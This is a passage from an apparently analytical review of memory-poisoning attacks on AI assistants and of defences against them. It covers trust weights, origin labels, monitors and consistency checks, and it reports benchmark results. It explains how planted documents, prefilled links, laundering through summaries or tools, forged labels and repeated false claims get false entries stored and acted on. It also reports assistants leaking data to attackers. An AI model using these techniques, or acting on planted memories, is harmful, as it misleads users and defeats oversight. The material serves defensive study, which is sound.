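When the needed evidence was labelled untrusted, the search returned none of it for any question, and 98 answers changed from right to wrong. In 96.2% of cases, the model's answer was a form of "I don't know." These answers contained no invented facts, but the memory was almost useless even without an attack. In ordinary use, evidence from email or a web search would be labelled untrusted. Karunanidhi estimates that a system with 10% of its evidence labelled untrusted would fail on about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer. An attacker who got a genuine source labelled untrusted could keep everything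 from that source out of the answers.

With the stronger weight, false entries still filled 8.8% of the retrieved text in the original test, or about 1.3 places in 15, which doesn't quite fit Karunanidhi's description of the weight as a filter that excludes untrusted content altogether. An entry drops out only when 15 others score higher, and the false entries started with a large lead in similarity. In the two other memories, the honest untrusted text got no places. The stronger weight therefore seems to exclude honest outside text more thoroughly than lies written to match the question.

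Karunanidhi concludes from these results that no value of the weight is usable, at least with similarity scores like those in the test. An attacker can raise an entry's similarity score by about as much as ordinary entries' scores differ, so a weight that stops the attacker also pushes honest outside text far down the ranking. This is plausible, but the experiment tested only two widely separated values.

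The paper proposes limiting how many of the retrieved entries may come from untrusted channels, while reserving some places so that untrusted evidence is never excluded entirely. Nobody has tested this on Aegis. The limit would probably have to be tight, because allowing three places in 15 would have let in every false record in the original test. Even with a single place, the false record would probably take it, because it resembles the question more closely than honest untrusted text does.

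### Measuring what remains useful

Most studies of memory poisoning report an attack success rate, but Karunanidhi reports retained usefulness, which is accuracy under attack divided by accuracy without an attack. With the trust weight off, retained usefulness was 35% (0.300 / 0.850). The stronger trust weight raised it to 56%.

An assistant under attack can have a low attack success rate even when its memory is useless. If it gave the attacker's answer to 5 questions in 100 and answered "I don't know" to the other 95, its attack success rate would be only 5%. The rate also doesn't measure how much a defence harms the assistant when there is no attack. The fall from 0.8583 to 0.0417 happened in a memory with no false records, so there was no attack whose success could be measured.

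Retained usefulness is also limited because it counts a refusal to answer and a confident falsehood as equal failures. The difference matters to Ruth's employer, because a refusal delays an invoice while a falsehood gets it paid. Karunanidhi doesn't report how many of the wrong answers in the poisoned runs repeated the false value. A test of an assistant that can release payments would need that number as well as retained usefulness.

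### The same lie typed by the user

Every false record in the tests had the untrusted label. Aegis gives that label to web pages, tool outputs and messages from other agents, but it labels a user's own messages internal or privileged. Karunanidhi didn't test a lying user, so what follows about Ruth is an inference from the design of the system.

If Ruth's false statement and the true one both have the internal label, their trust terms are equal and cancel out. The similarity gap that trust can offset falls from 0.175 or 0.544 to zero, so the false statement ranks first if it has any advantage in similarity. The ranking is the same as without the trust weight, so the most relevant measured accuracy is the 0.300 from the undefended run. Ruth's private entries would also skip the language model stage of the screen unless one of the injection rules had flagged them.

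The stronger weight could even help her. In the invented example below, she asks the assistant to approve an invoice. The memory holds her false claim that she is the finance lead. It also holds a staff directory result, saved earlier from a tool, that names someone else. For comparison, the table includes the same false claim from a web page. The scores leave out the three other terms.

| Entry | Similarity | Trust | Score, shipped weight | Score, stronger weight |
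|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's claim, typed by her | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.525 | 0.560 |
| The same claim from a web page | 0.70 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.315 |
| Staff directory result | 0.90 | 0 | 0.540 | 0.405 |

With the shipped weight, the directory entry ranks just above Ruth's lie. The stronger weight pushes the lie from the web page further down, as intended, but also puts Ruth's lie well above the directory entry. If enough of her other messages mention invoices, the directory entry may not reach the model.

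Ruth's remarks come up in sessions about other things, so they may resemble the request less closely than the simulated attacker's records, which were written to match a question. But Ruth writes the request herself and can word it to match her earlier claims, while the simulated attacker had to guess what the user would ask. If all twelve of her remarks matched the request well, they could fill 12 of the 15 places.

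Aegis isn't unusual in trusting the user. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, designed a defence against malicious emails and calendar invitations, and it assumes that the user is fully trusted. In one version, a language model rates each new entry and the system computes two values:

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × reliability

danger = type × (1 − origin)

The system stores an entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its danger is below 0.6. The type score runs from 0 for a fact to 1 for an instruction. The origin score is 1.0 for a statement by the user and 0.2 for an untrusted email. An instruction in an untrusted email therefore has a danger of 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, and the system rejects it.

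For anything the user types, the danger is type × (1 − 1.0) = 0, so Ruth's claim passes the danger test however the model classifies it. If the model rates its utility and reliability at 0.5 each, its usefulness is 0.5 and the system stores it. A plain fact from any other source also has zero danger, because its type is 0. A false fact in a stranger's email therefore only has to pass the usefulness test, and it does if the model rates it as essential, even with a reliability of zero. The design of Torres and colleagues suits the attacks they had in mind, in which an outsider or a colleague sends the user a misleading message, but it doesn't protect an employer from a user who lies to the assistant directly.

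A designer could label users' claims about their own authority as untrusted. That would penalize Ruth's claim, but also the real finance lead's honest statement, which could then disappear as the evidence did when accuracy fell to 0.0417. It would be safer for the assistant to check the staff directory when the request arrives and give the result directly to the model, so that Ruth's remarks can't crowd it out during retrieval.

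## Outside text recorded as the user's own words

Aegis, the memory store in Karunanidhi's test, assigns high trust to what users type and low trust to what comes from web pages and tools. This works only if each entry is labeled with its true source. When outside text is recorded as something the user said, it gets the user's level of trust, so whoever wrote it can gain that trust without needing access to the user's account.

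### Links that write the user's message

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were already trying this. Their websites have buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled message that asks for the summary but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prefilled messages of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries. All the companies were real businesses, some in health and finance, and one sold security products. Free software lets anyone with a website add such a button.

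These figures count attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction or whether any recommendation changed. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier in Copilot no longer occurred. The sample came from email, so it missed buttons whose links nobody emailed. The searches Microsoft published for security teams look for words such as "remember" and "trusted", so they might miss a link that only stated a false fact.

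The link puts the company's sentence in the box where the user types. A system that assigns trust by channel would record that sentence as the user's own, unless it treats messages filled in by a link differently. The company can do this without breaking into an account or forging a label. Microsoft warns of the same result when someone persuades a user to copy a prompt and paste it into the assistant.

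### A document that invents facts about its reader

Experiments can measure how often such attempts work, which Microsoft's count can't. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied what they call sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker controls a document that the user gives the assistant, such as a news article, a legal filing or a piece of code. The attacker adds text to it that gets the assistant to store an invented fact about the user, for example that they always want exported files sent to a certain address. The attacker never sees the memory or takes part in later conversations. The stored entry reads like any other note about the user and has no effect until the user makes a request it seems relevant to.

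The researchers found the added text by automated search. One language model proposed wordings and another explained why they failed, until a single template worked with many documents and many false claims. They tested this template on 700 document-claim pairs. In 500, the claim concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, or how the assistant should talk. In the other 200, the claim was meant to change what the assistant does with its tools.

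The researchers tested the later stages by putting false entries among ordinary ones in a memory and starting new sessions. This let them test even models that had stored few false entries themselves. The table gives the results for the claims about actions. Retrieval and effect were measured on requests about a related subject.

| Model | Stored, when the assistant writes its own memory | Stored, when a separate program writes it | Retrieved later | Changed the assistant's actions, once retrieved |
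|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 95% | 80% |

In *Hidden in Memory*, the range of 60% to 89% in the last column is a share of the cases in which the false entry was both stored and retrieved. The paper's abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, instead describes it as a share of successful injections. For the whole chain from document to action, success rates on related requests were 3.0% to 66.0%. The 3.0% probably belongs to Claude, which rarely stored the claims. Claude still acted on 60% of the false entries it retrieved, so its protection came almost entirely from not storing them. On unrelated requests, the memory returned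 the false entry only 13% to 18% of the time.

Claims about preferences and beliefs were easier to plant. When the assistant wrote its own memory, Claude stored 64.2% of them and GPT-5.5 stored 99.8%. Invented personal attributes, the category closest to Ruth's job title, were among the harder claims to plant.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of three assistants' live websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false entry in 24 cases and Kimi in 22. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked in their tests, so the results suggest that the tests resembled the real products, but the 96% rate for ChatGPT and Claude isn't an estimate of how often attacks on them succeed in general.

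In one defence, the researchers wrapped the document in markers that labelled it untrusted and told the model not to form memories from it. This protects the memory only if the model follows the label, and the results varied widely between models. On claims about preferences and beliefs, the storage rate fell from 99.8% to 4.6% on GPT-5.5, but only from 99.4% to 69.6% on GPT-5.4 and from 96.2% to 78.8% on DeepSeek. Another defence used optimised instructions and reduced the rate on Kimi to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the researchers adapted the attack to those instructions.

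### Polite emails and a single bad tool result

Torres and colleagues tested a similar attack, GhostWriter, through emails and calendar invitations. They ran 16 scenarios on five memory systems with four models, after each system had processed a simulated working week. In one scenario, an email states that a colleague's address has changed, and the assistant later sends the user's message to the attacker. The false content entered memory about 98% of the time and changed the assistant's behaviour about 60% of the time. Most of the systems keep nearly everything they read, and only the two that rewrite text before storing it sometimes lost the false content.

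The wording of an attack affected filtering much more than it affected the memory. PromptArmor, a filter running on GPT-5.4 mini, caught 85% of the attacks phrased as commands but 6% of those phrased as false facts or polite requests.

The usefulness and danger scores that Torres and colleagues designed did little better. On GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a memory that used them still stored at least 70% of the false facts and polite requests. The formula makes this likely because it gives contact details a type score of 0.1. A new address in an untrusted email therefore has a danger of 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08, far below the limit of 0.6. A stricter version, with a seven-point checklist and a second model reviewing the result, cut storage to 15% on average for three of the models but only to 77% for Llama 3.1 8B. Nobody has tested it against an attacker who knows how it works.

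*MemoryDojo* measures the lasting effect of a single exposure. It adds the attacker's text to one tool result in a long sequence of tasks, then lets ordinary work continue. The benchmark has 155 such sequences and covers five memory systems. One set of results used GPT-5.6-Luna, attack text tuned to each memory system, and sequences that stayed within one kind of work. In these, the assistant did what the attacker wanted in between 9.31% of later tasks, with Graphiti, and the already reported 46.26%, with Letta.

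First loading about 50 harmless conversations gave some protection. On sequences that mixed several kinds of work, it cut Letta's retrieval rate from 55.66% to 7.94%, and the attacker's text affected none of Letta's later tasks. It helped Memora less, and the assistant using Memora still did what the attacker wanted at least once in 45.16% of the sequences.

The false content also multiplied without further action by the attacker. When an assistant acts on a false entry, its memory may store a record of the action, and that record repeats the claim. In the single-domain tests with tuned text, 37% to 63% of sessions that retrieved false content got at least some of it from entries written or altered after the original. Several such entries can make an invented instruction look like an established practice.

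### Deciding what an entry may do when it is written

In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Yedidel Louck proposes a defence that restricts each memory entry according to the channel it came through, regardless of its wording. A monitor, a program separate from the language model, labels the entry with its channel and fixes at that moment what the entry may do. Entries from outside text can't support a consequential action such as making a payment, changing a setting or releasing data. The assistant's own notes may inform answers. Entries from the user or a trusted tool may support actions.

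Suppose an email gives a new bank account for one of the company's suppliers. Weeks later, the user asks the assistant to pay that supplier, and it proposes to use the new account. The monitor then takes these steps:

1. It reads the account number in the proposed payment.
2. It looks for untrusted entries, among those the assistant retrieved, that support this number. If there are none, the payment goes ahead.
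3. It counts the independent trusted parties that confirm the number, such as the company's supplier register and the bank. Two are enough.
4. With fewer than two, it asks the user to authorise the payment. The authorisation works once, and only for this account and amount.
5. Without an authorisation, it blocks the payment.

The untrusted label has to last until the payment, which may be weeks away. Louck describes three kinds of laundering that remove the label in other designs.

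The assistant can obscure where outside text came from by summarising it. If it summarises an email in a note, the note looks like the assistant's own conclusion. In Louck's design, a note takes the lowest trust level of anything that went into it, so a note based on an untrusted email stays untrusted.

A trusted tool can hide the source of outside text by passing it on, which is how the attack succeeded again in Singh's simulation. If the assistant gives the email to an accounting tool and the tool returns the account number, the number seems to come from the accounts. Louck's monitor marks a tool's output as untrusted whenever any of its inputs was untrusted, without tracking what happens inside the tool. This covers only the inputs that the assistant passes to the tool, so the operator has to keep any tool that fetches web pages by itself off the trusted list.

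Manufactured corroboration is the version of this attack closest to Ruth's twelve sessions. The attacker puts the same account number in an email, a shared document and a web page, and a memory system that counts entries treats them as three sources that agree. Louck's monitor gives outside entries no weight, however many there are. A document's claim that the finance department has checked the number also adds no weight, because the claim has the same origin as the rest of the document.

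This rule doesn't require anyone to estimate how correlated repeated claims are, as discounting them by their correlation would. But it also gives no weight to real agreement. If three newspapers independently reported that a supplier had moved, the monitor would still require two trusted parties to confirm it.

Louck compared the design with others on eight models. Each figure for laundered attacks is an average over the three routes.

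| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Confirmed honest actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Record of what each entry derives from | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Authority fixed to origin | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The trust score stopped every direct attack but made no difference to the laundered ones. This follows from Louck's scoring rule, which accepts a value if any supporting entry looks harmless or if it appears in two entries. In a separate, more informative test, a language model rated each entry from 0 to 100 for malice, and Louck varied the rating at which the system blocked it, using 81 laundered attacks and 27 honest actions. One setting let through 3.7% of the attacks but only 33.3% of the honest actions. The strictest setting that allowed all the honest actions let through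 25.9% of the attacks. As with the hospital score, no setting both stopped every attack and allowed every honest action.

### What the proof assumes and establishes

Louck also checked the design with TLC, a program that checks every state a formal model can reach. The model is small. It has three memory slots, allows at most two sessions and requires two confirmations. Its attacker can add outside text and launder it. TLC examined all 3,270 reachable states and found none in which outside text led to a consequential action without two independent trusted confirmations or the user's authorisation.

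TLC found a failure when the rule relied on an entry's wording or on a record of its derivation that laundering can alter. The failure took three steps: the attacker's text enters memory, the assistant paraphrases it, and the assistant acts on it. TLC also found a failure when the system didn't permanently record an entry's origin as the entry was written.

A result for three entries and two sessions may not hold for a real memory, so Louck added an argument by induction. TLC confirmed that every step from a state that meets the safety condition leads to another state that meets it, including steps from states the model could never reach. If the starting state is also safe, the memory stays safe however long it runs. Louck argues by hand that none of the steps depends on the number of entries or sessions, but there is not yet a fully computer-checked proof for every size.

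The result holds because laundering, in the model, changes an entry's wording and its recorded links to other entries, and Louck's rule uses neither. The assumptions therefore matter more than the checking. The monitor has to label every entry correctly, the attacker can't forge a label or give the user's authorisation, and the trusted parties have to be independent. The proof doesn't show whether a particular product meets these conditions. It also doesn't show whether a statement is true, because the safety condition refers only to where an entry came from and who confirmed it.

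### Results on attacks that others designed

Louck also reproduced four published attacks and ran them on the eight models, so that the results wouldn't depend only on attacks made for the study. None of the 1,152 runs with the defence succeeded, compared with 38.2% of runs without it. Without a defence, the success rate ranged from 7% for an attack that works through ordinary conversation to 78% for one that sends the user's data to an outside address. A record of derivation didn't reduce the 78% rate. The assistant completed 264 of 384 harmless tasks both with and without the defence.

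Louck placed 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 other sessions between the false entry and the request that triggered it. Whatever the gap, the attack never succeeded with the defence, and it succeeded 51% to 61% of the time without it. A label of origin doesn't change with waiting or repetition, so it needs no half-life, unlike a trust score that decays.

The label also survived consolidation. Louck connected the monitor to mem0, the product that dropped the source of the remark about Alice in Kwon's main experiment. None of 96 attacks succeeded, compared with 50.0% without the monitor, and the assistant carried out the same 95 of 96 honest actions either way. The monitor stores its labels separately, so mem0 can rewrite an entry without changing its permissions.

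These zeros come from a fixed rule, so a different model shouldn't change them as long as the labels are right. But the rule requires the user's approval for every action that depends on an unconfirmed fact from outside, and Louck hasn't measured how often that would happen in daily use. Confirmation by trusted parties reduces the need for approval. When Louck removed that option, task success fell from 96% to 77%.

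The defence covers the assistant's actions but not its answers, so a stored note that praises a company can still influence what the assistant recommends, although the design would show the user where the note came from. The buttons that Microsoft found are meant to influence recommendations, so a monitor that labelled their text correctly would still not block the biased answer.

### When the label is wrong

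Everything in this design depends on the label, so an attacker has a reason to go after it. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, tested a forged label on assistants that run on small devices and share what they have learned. Their memory gives each entry a score:

score = (value − λ × harm) / size

The weight λ sets how much harm counts. Harm includes a provenance risk, which depends on whether an entry came from outside, from another device or from the assistant itself. It also depends on how much the entry resembles an instruction and how often it has reinforced itself across sessions.

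With four poisoned entries in memory, attacks succeeded 75% of the time when the risk score left out provenance. When the score included provenance, no attacks succeeded, even with fifteen poisoned entries. When the attacker forged the provenance label so that the entries seemed to be the assistant's own, fifteen entries raised the success rate to 30%. The other parts of the score probably kept it from going higher. They would have less to detect in a plain false fact, because it doesn't look like an instruction.

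Wu and colleagues do not make clear how this score treats repetition. They describe suspicious entries as unreinforced in one passage, but in another they give low self-reinforcement as a reason to admit an honest entry. Repetition would make Ruth's claim look more trustworthy under the first description and more suspicious under the second.

In Louck's design, an attacker would want to forge the label of the user or a trusted tool. The monitor would then find no untrusted entry and would allow the action without looking for confirmation. Louck therefore wants trusted tools to prove their identity cryptographically. That doesn't help with a link that fills in the user's message, because the message comes from the user's account. One of Louck's four published attacks works through conversation, and the test labelled its text as untrusted. If the same words had arrived as the user's own message,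 the rule would have given them authority to act.

### Who counts as independent

Two trusted parties protect a payment only if a single mistake or break-in can't affect both. Louck counts them as independent if they have separate cryptographic identities, belong to different administrative domains and use different data sources. A company's supplier register and its bank would qualify, but two services from one vendor would not.

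In a test on three models, the attacker took control of some trusted parties and had them confirm a false value. The table compares a monitor that counts every party with a monitor that counts only one party per domain.

| Parties under the attacker's control | Confirmations required | Attack success, every party counted | Attack success, one per domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Two from different domains | 2 | 67% | 67% |
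| Two from the same domain | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Two from different domains | 3 | 0% | 0% |

Counting by domain helped only when the two parties were related, and in those cases it stopped every attack. But the monitor needs information about the relation. Suppose Ruth's company has a staff directory and a payroll system, run by different departments, and both copy job titles from one personnel file. An error in that file would produce two confirmations, and the monitor would treat them as independent unless someone had given it a record of the shared file.

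Requiring a third confirmation protects against two compromised parties, but a legitimate action with only two confirmations then has to wait for the user. Louck suggests two confirmations for routine, reversible actions and three or more for large payments or changes to permissions.

### A correct label on a false statement

Ruth types her claim herself, so the monitor correctly records the user as its origin, and it allows entries from the user to support actions. When she asks for the invoice to be approved, the monitor finds no untrusted entry behind the request and doesn't look for confirmation. Her claim from the first session alone would have been enough to pass this check.

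The label is "user" whether or not Ruth is lying, so it can't help determine whether she is telling the truth. Under Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds that she is truthful by 1, which leaves them unchanged.

Asking the user for authorisation has the same weakness as the confirmation step in Faizan's proposal, because Ruth answers the request. The design works better when a whole team shares a memory, because it treats another user's message as outside text. If a colleague used his own account to tell the team's assistant lies about Ruth, those lies would not authorise the assistant to act, provided the monitor correctly identifies which of them is typing.

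False claims about a person's role might get through even when they are labelled correctly. The monitor checks the values an action would use, such as the account that receives a payment. Suppose a planted document calls Ruth the finance lead, and she approves a genuine supplier's invoice. The account number is correct and didn't come from an untrusted entry. The false entry affects whether she may approve the payment, which isn't part of the payment details. It could therefore influence the decision undetected, unless the operator made the user's authority one of the values the monitor checks.

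Labelling users' claims about their own authority as untrusted would do less harm here than in Aegis, because two trusted sources could confirm an honest claim. Neither the staff directory nor Ruth's manager would confirm hers, while the real finance lead would need confirmation only once. Nobody has tested this version. The software would have to recognise such claims by their content, which the design otherwise avoids. Louck's formal model also has no step that revokes authority, so a finance lead who changed jobs would keep her approval rights in the assistant's memory until somebody removed the entry.

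## Checking a new statement against what is already stored

A label of origin can't separate Ruth's false job title from an honest colleague's true one. A consistency check uses what the memory already holds about the same person. It has four steps:

1. It reduces the new statement to a person, an attribute and a value, such as Ruth, job, finance lead.
2. It searches the memory for entries about the same person and attribute.
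3. It decides whether the old and new values can both be true now. "Finance lead" fits with "joined the company in 2019" but not with "junior buyer".
4. If they conflict, it overwrites the old entry, keeps both, holds the new one back or asks the user.

Each step can fail even when every user tells the truth. The search may miss the old entry if a user once said that she orders stock for the warehouse but never gave her job title. The third step requires general knowledge, because people can change jobs but not birthplaces, and someone can prefer coffee in the morning and milk in the evening without contradiction. At the fourth step, every option risks some error.

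| Response to a conflict | If the new statement is true | If the new statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the old entry | The memory is correct at once | The lie replaces the truth |
| Keep both | Answers depend on which entry the search returns | The same, but the truth is still there |
| Hold the new entry back | The assistant works from an outdated fact | The truth stands |
| Ask the user | The user answers one extra question | The result depends on who answers |

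Gao and colleagues describe a version that compares new entries only with trusted ones and looks for any that overwrite, redirect or contradict them. To measure how much a defence harms honest users, they remove a fact that the assistant needs from its starting information and supply it later as a genuine update. A defence that rejected every update would stop every attack but fail the questions that depend on that fact.

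### An honest promotion and a steady lie

Suppose Ruth has never told the assistant her real job. Suppose also that her colleague Nadia, a junior buyer, really does become a finance lead.

| Session | Nadia | Result of the check | Ruth | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mentions that she is a junior buyer | Nothing to compare | Claims to be the finance lead | Nothing to compare |
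| 2 to 8 | Mentions her buying work | Agreement | Repeats the claim | Agreement |
| 9 | Mentions her promotion to finance lead | Conflict | Repeats the claim | Agreement |
| 10 to 12 | Mentions her new job | Conflict, unless someone has settled it | Repeats the claim | Agreement |
| 13 | Asks for an invoice approval | Her job may still be in dispute | Asks for an invoice approval | Her job has never been in dispute |

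The check works as designed when it flags Nadia, who is honest, and passes Ruth, who is lying, because only Nadia's statements conflict. A contradiction is evidence that something changed, and honest people's circumstances change more often than a liar's prepared story does.

In an invented example, 60 of 1,000 employees get a new job in a year and tell the assistant, and another five falsely claim to have one. All 60 had mentioned their old job, but only one of the five liars had. The check therefore flags 61 conflicts, one of which involves a lie. Lies make up 7.7% of all claims to a new job (5 of 65) but 1.6% of the flagged ones (1 of 61), so a flagged claim is less likely to be a lie than a new-job claim in general. The other four lies go unflagged, along with hundreds of honest first statements about people's jobs.

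Even the liar who slipped can claim a promotion, and her history then looks exactly like Nadia's.

### How well memory systems resolve conflicts

These histories assume that the check works perfectly. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well six real memory systems handle conflicting statements. It simulated about 52 sessions over four years for each of 12 invented users. Each user's history runs to roughly 204,000 tokens and contains three kinds of conflict.

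For changing facts, a language model generates a new value for one or two parts of the user's life, such as employment, health or home. Rules keep the changes plausible, for example by preventing immediate reversals. For false contradictions, the user's true birthplace, family background or education appears in one session, and a wrong value appears 10 to 45 sessions later. Condition-bound facts are preferences that hold only in certain circumstances, as in the coffee and milk example. The histories also include similar facts about friends and relatives, which a careless search could return as the user's own.

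Each question comes right after the session that completes the conflict. The last column of the table gives the share of false contradictions that the system recognised as contradictions when asked.

| Memory system | Changing facts answered correctly | False contradictions answered correctly | Condition-bound facts answered correctly | Contradiction recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 36.0% | 26.4% | 71.2% | 25.0% |
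| LangMem | 49.7% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 20.8% |
| Letta | 39.6% | 22.2% | 84.4% | 20.3% |
| MemOS | 37.9% | 43.8% | 84.5% | 23.6% |
| Mem0 | 12.2% | 19.4% | 76.7% | 15.3% |
| Memobase | 40.6% | 41.7% | 24.3% | 6.9% |

No system correctly answered half of the questions about changing facts or false contradictions. Memobase often gave the true birthplace without detecting that the history contained two birthplaces, so a correct answer doesn't show that the system checked for a contradiction. Most errors occurred because the right entry wasn't among the top three search results. On changing facts, however, LangMem found the right entry for 78.4% of the questions but answered only 49.7% correctly.

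All six systems did worse when the competing statements were 20 to 25 sessions apart than when they were 5 to 10 apart. Nadia's case is therefore harder if she worked as a buyer for years before her promotion.

The benchmark is still easier than dealing with a real liar, because in it a later statement about employment is always true and a later statement that contradicts the birthplace is always false. A system could get both kinds right by sorting attributes into those that change and those that don't, without judging anyone's honesty. The benchmark leaves out false statements about things that can change, such as Ruth's claim about her title. A system that sorted attributes this way would accept that title even if she had called herself a junior buyer for months.

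*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tested models from 2024 on changes of opinion over 10 to 50 simulated sessions. It scored how well each model acknowledged and tried to reconcile contradictions with earlier sessions. The scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 when the model saw only the current session, and from 0.58 to 0.81 when it also received the five most relevant earlier ones. The first range is suspiciously high, because a model that can't see an earlier session can't find a contradiction with it. Perhaps users often mentioned their former view in the new session. If so, the scores are weak evidence of how well models find conflicts in memory.

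Myakala and colleagues also report a trade-off in which models that follow real changes of mind are worse at keeping a user's view stable when nothing has changed. With earlier sessions supplied, GPT-4o scored 0.83 on following changes and 0.61 on stability, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81. The trade-off is plausible, but these results are weak evidence for it. Across all seven models, the two scores tend to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.5. Also, the stability formula, as printed, compares the direction of the model's change with that of the user's true change in sessions where the user's view stays the same. A change of zero has no direction, and the formula would give every model a perfect score.

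### Comparing several memories with one another

A check can also compare the conclusions that stored entries lead to, rather than their wording. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence of this kind for entries that look harmless alone. In one example, a stored rule to put urgent-looking emails first seems sensible, but it leads the agent to act on a phishing email when one arrives.

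A-MemGuard works when the agent retrieves memories for a request:

1. It takes the most relevant entries, four in the main tests.
2. For each entry separately, the model writes out what the entry implies for the request.
3. It reduces this reasoning to a chain of things and relations, such as email, looks urgent, act first.
4. It scores how far each chain departs from the others and discards entries whose score is above a threshold.
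5. It stores the discarded chains as lessons in a second memory. If the agent's next plan resembles a lesson, the agent has to revise the plan.

Wei and colleagues state that this approach assumes most stored entries are honest, the attacker adds only a few, and the user acts in good faith.

Tests of the defence used GPT-4o-mini and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, with two search methods. In the direct attacks, the attacker wrote false entries into the memory of a question-answering agent or a health-records agent. In the indirect attack, the attacker planted entries by asking questions, as in the MINJA experiments by Dong and colleagues.

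| Test and stage | Attack success without a defence | With A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Health records, retrieval | 100% | 0% to 2.1% |
| Health records, final result | 100% | 6.4% to 36.2% |
| Question answering, final result | 28.2% to 53.8% | 18.0% to 42.9% |
| Planted through questions, final result | 66.3% to 66.7% | 23.3% to 25.6% |

According to the paper's summary, attack success fell by over 95%. This is true for retrieval on the health records, but in the final results attack success fell by 64% to 94% on health records and only 11% to 36% on question answering. The health-record percentages are consistent with a set of 47 questions, so the best and worst final results on those records are probably 3 and 17 successful attacks.

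Accuracy on honest questions rose in four of the eight setups and fell in the other four, by up to 11.7 percentage points. In all eight, it was still higher than with any of the three rival defences.

Retrieving more memories helped. In one health-records setup, going from two retrieved memories to eight cut the attack's success rate from 42.1% to 4.3% and raised accuracy on honest questions from 46.8% to 66.0%. This fits the idea that retrieved memories act like votes, since a few false entries are less likely to dominate a larger sample.

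### Why the vote turns against the truth

Once most of the relevant entries are false, a larger sample makes a false majority more likely. The figures below give the chance of a false majority if a search draws entries at random from a large number of relevant ones and the majority wins.

| Share of relevant entries that are false | Five entries retrieved | Nine entries retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
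| 40% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 98.0% |

Retrieving nine entries instead of five protects the memory if fewer than half of the stored entries relevant to the request are false. If more than half are false, it protects the false statement instead. Ruth's memory may hold a thousand true entries about spreadsheets and holidays, but if all twelve entries about her authority are false, the false share is 100% for a request that depends on her authority.

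Her twelve entries also lead to the same chain of reasoning, in which Ruth is the finance lead and the finance lead approves invoices. They all agree, so A-MemGuard has nothing to discard. If the memory also held one true entry naming the real finance lead, that entry would be the outlier, and A-MemGuard could discard it and store the true reasoning as a mistake to avoid.

If the memory merges her twelve remarks into one entry, there is no vote. The adaptation of A-MemGuard in *MemForm* (2026) skips the comparison when it has only one record.

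In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) tested attacks in which the attacker wrote forged records that supported one another directly into the memory. On the health-records task, A-MemGuard stopped none of the 50 attacks on any of three models, whether it used simple rules or a language model as judge. On two other tasks, where the agent also saw real evidence while deciding, the rule-based version cut attack success from 52% to 46% and from 48% to 38%. With 50 trials each, chance could explain both differences. Ruth can't write to the memory directly, but she can create entries that support one another by repeating a false statement.

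The defence also raises many false alarms. *MAFIA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ran the defence's official code and found that it flagged 72% to 81% of the false entries the agent retrieved, but also 41% to 48% of the honest ones. A flag therefore at most doubles the odds that an entry is false. If one in four retrieved entries is false, at least about 60% of the flagged entries are still honest.

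*SMSR* (2026) tested a simplified version and got a better result. The check compared the model's answers with and without the memory, and used the answer without it if the two differed. Only 3.8% of 450 attacks with a single false entry succeeded. But the questions concerned one company's internal policies, which the model couldn't know without the memory. An honest entry about those policies would probably also change the answer, so the check would reject it too. According to *SMSR*, the check also weakens when the attacker adapts to it.

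*MEMSAD* (2026) points out that A-MemGuard also has a practical drawback. A-MemGuard compares entries when the agent reads them, so a false entry stays in the memory and the comparison has to be repeated for every later question. With eight memories, the model has to write eight separate pieces of reasoning before it answers. *MEMSAD* suggests adding a check when an entry is written.

### Keeping dated versions

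If the memory overwrites Nadia's old job, it loses the evidence that she had a different one. It could instead keep both jobs with their dates and sources: junior buyer from January to August and finance lead since September, both stated by Nadia. The assistant would use the later job for today's invoice and the earlier one for a question about who could approve an invoice in March. If the promotion turned out to be false, an administrator could restore the earlier job.

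Tao and colleagues recommend storing the time, source and conditions of each fact, but they didn't compare the same system with and without this information. They did test whether systems recognised a real change and put the old and new values in the right order. The best system, MemOS, did this in 38.2% of cases.

Keeping dated versions of a stored statement makes conflicts easier to interpret and mistakes easier to undo. Dated versions don't reveal Ruth's false statement, because her record would contain only one value, unchanged since the first session.

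### Asking the user to confirm

A question is most useful when the person who answers it didn't make the claim. The effect follows from Bayes' rule:

odds after a yes = odds before × P(yes if the claim is true) / P(yes if the claim is false)

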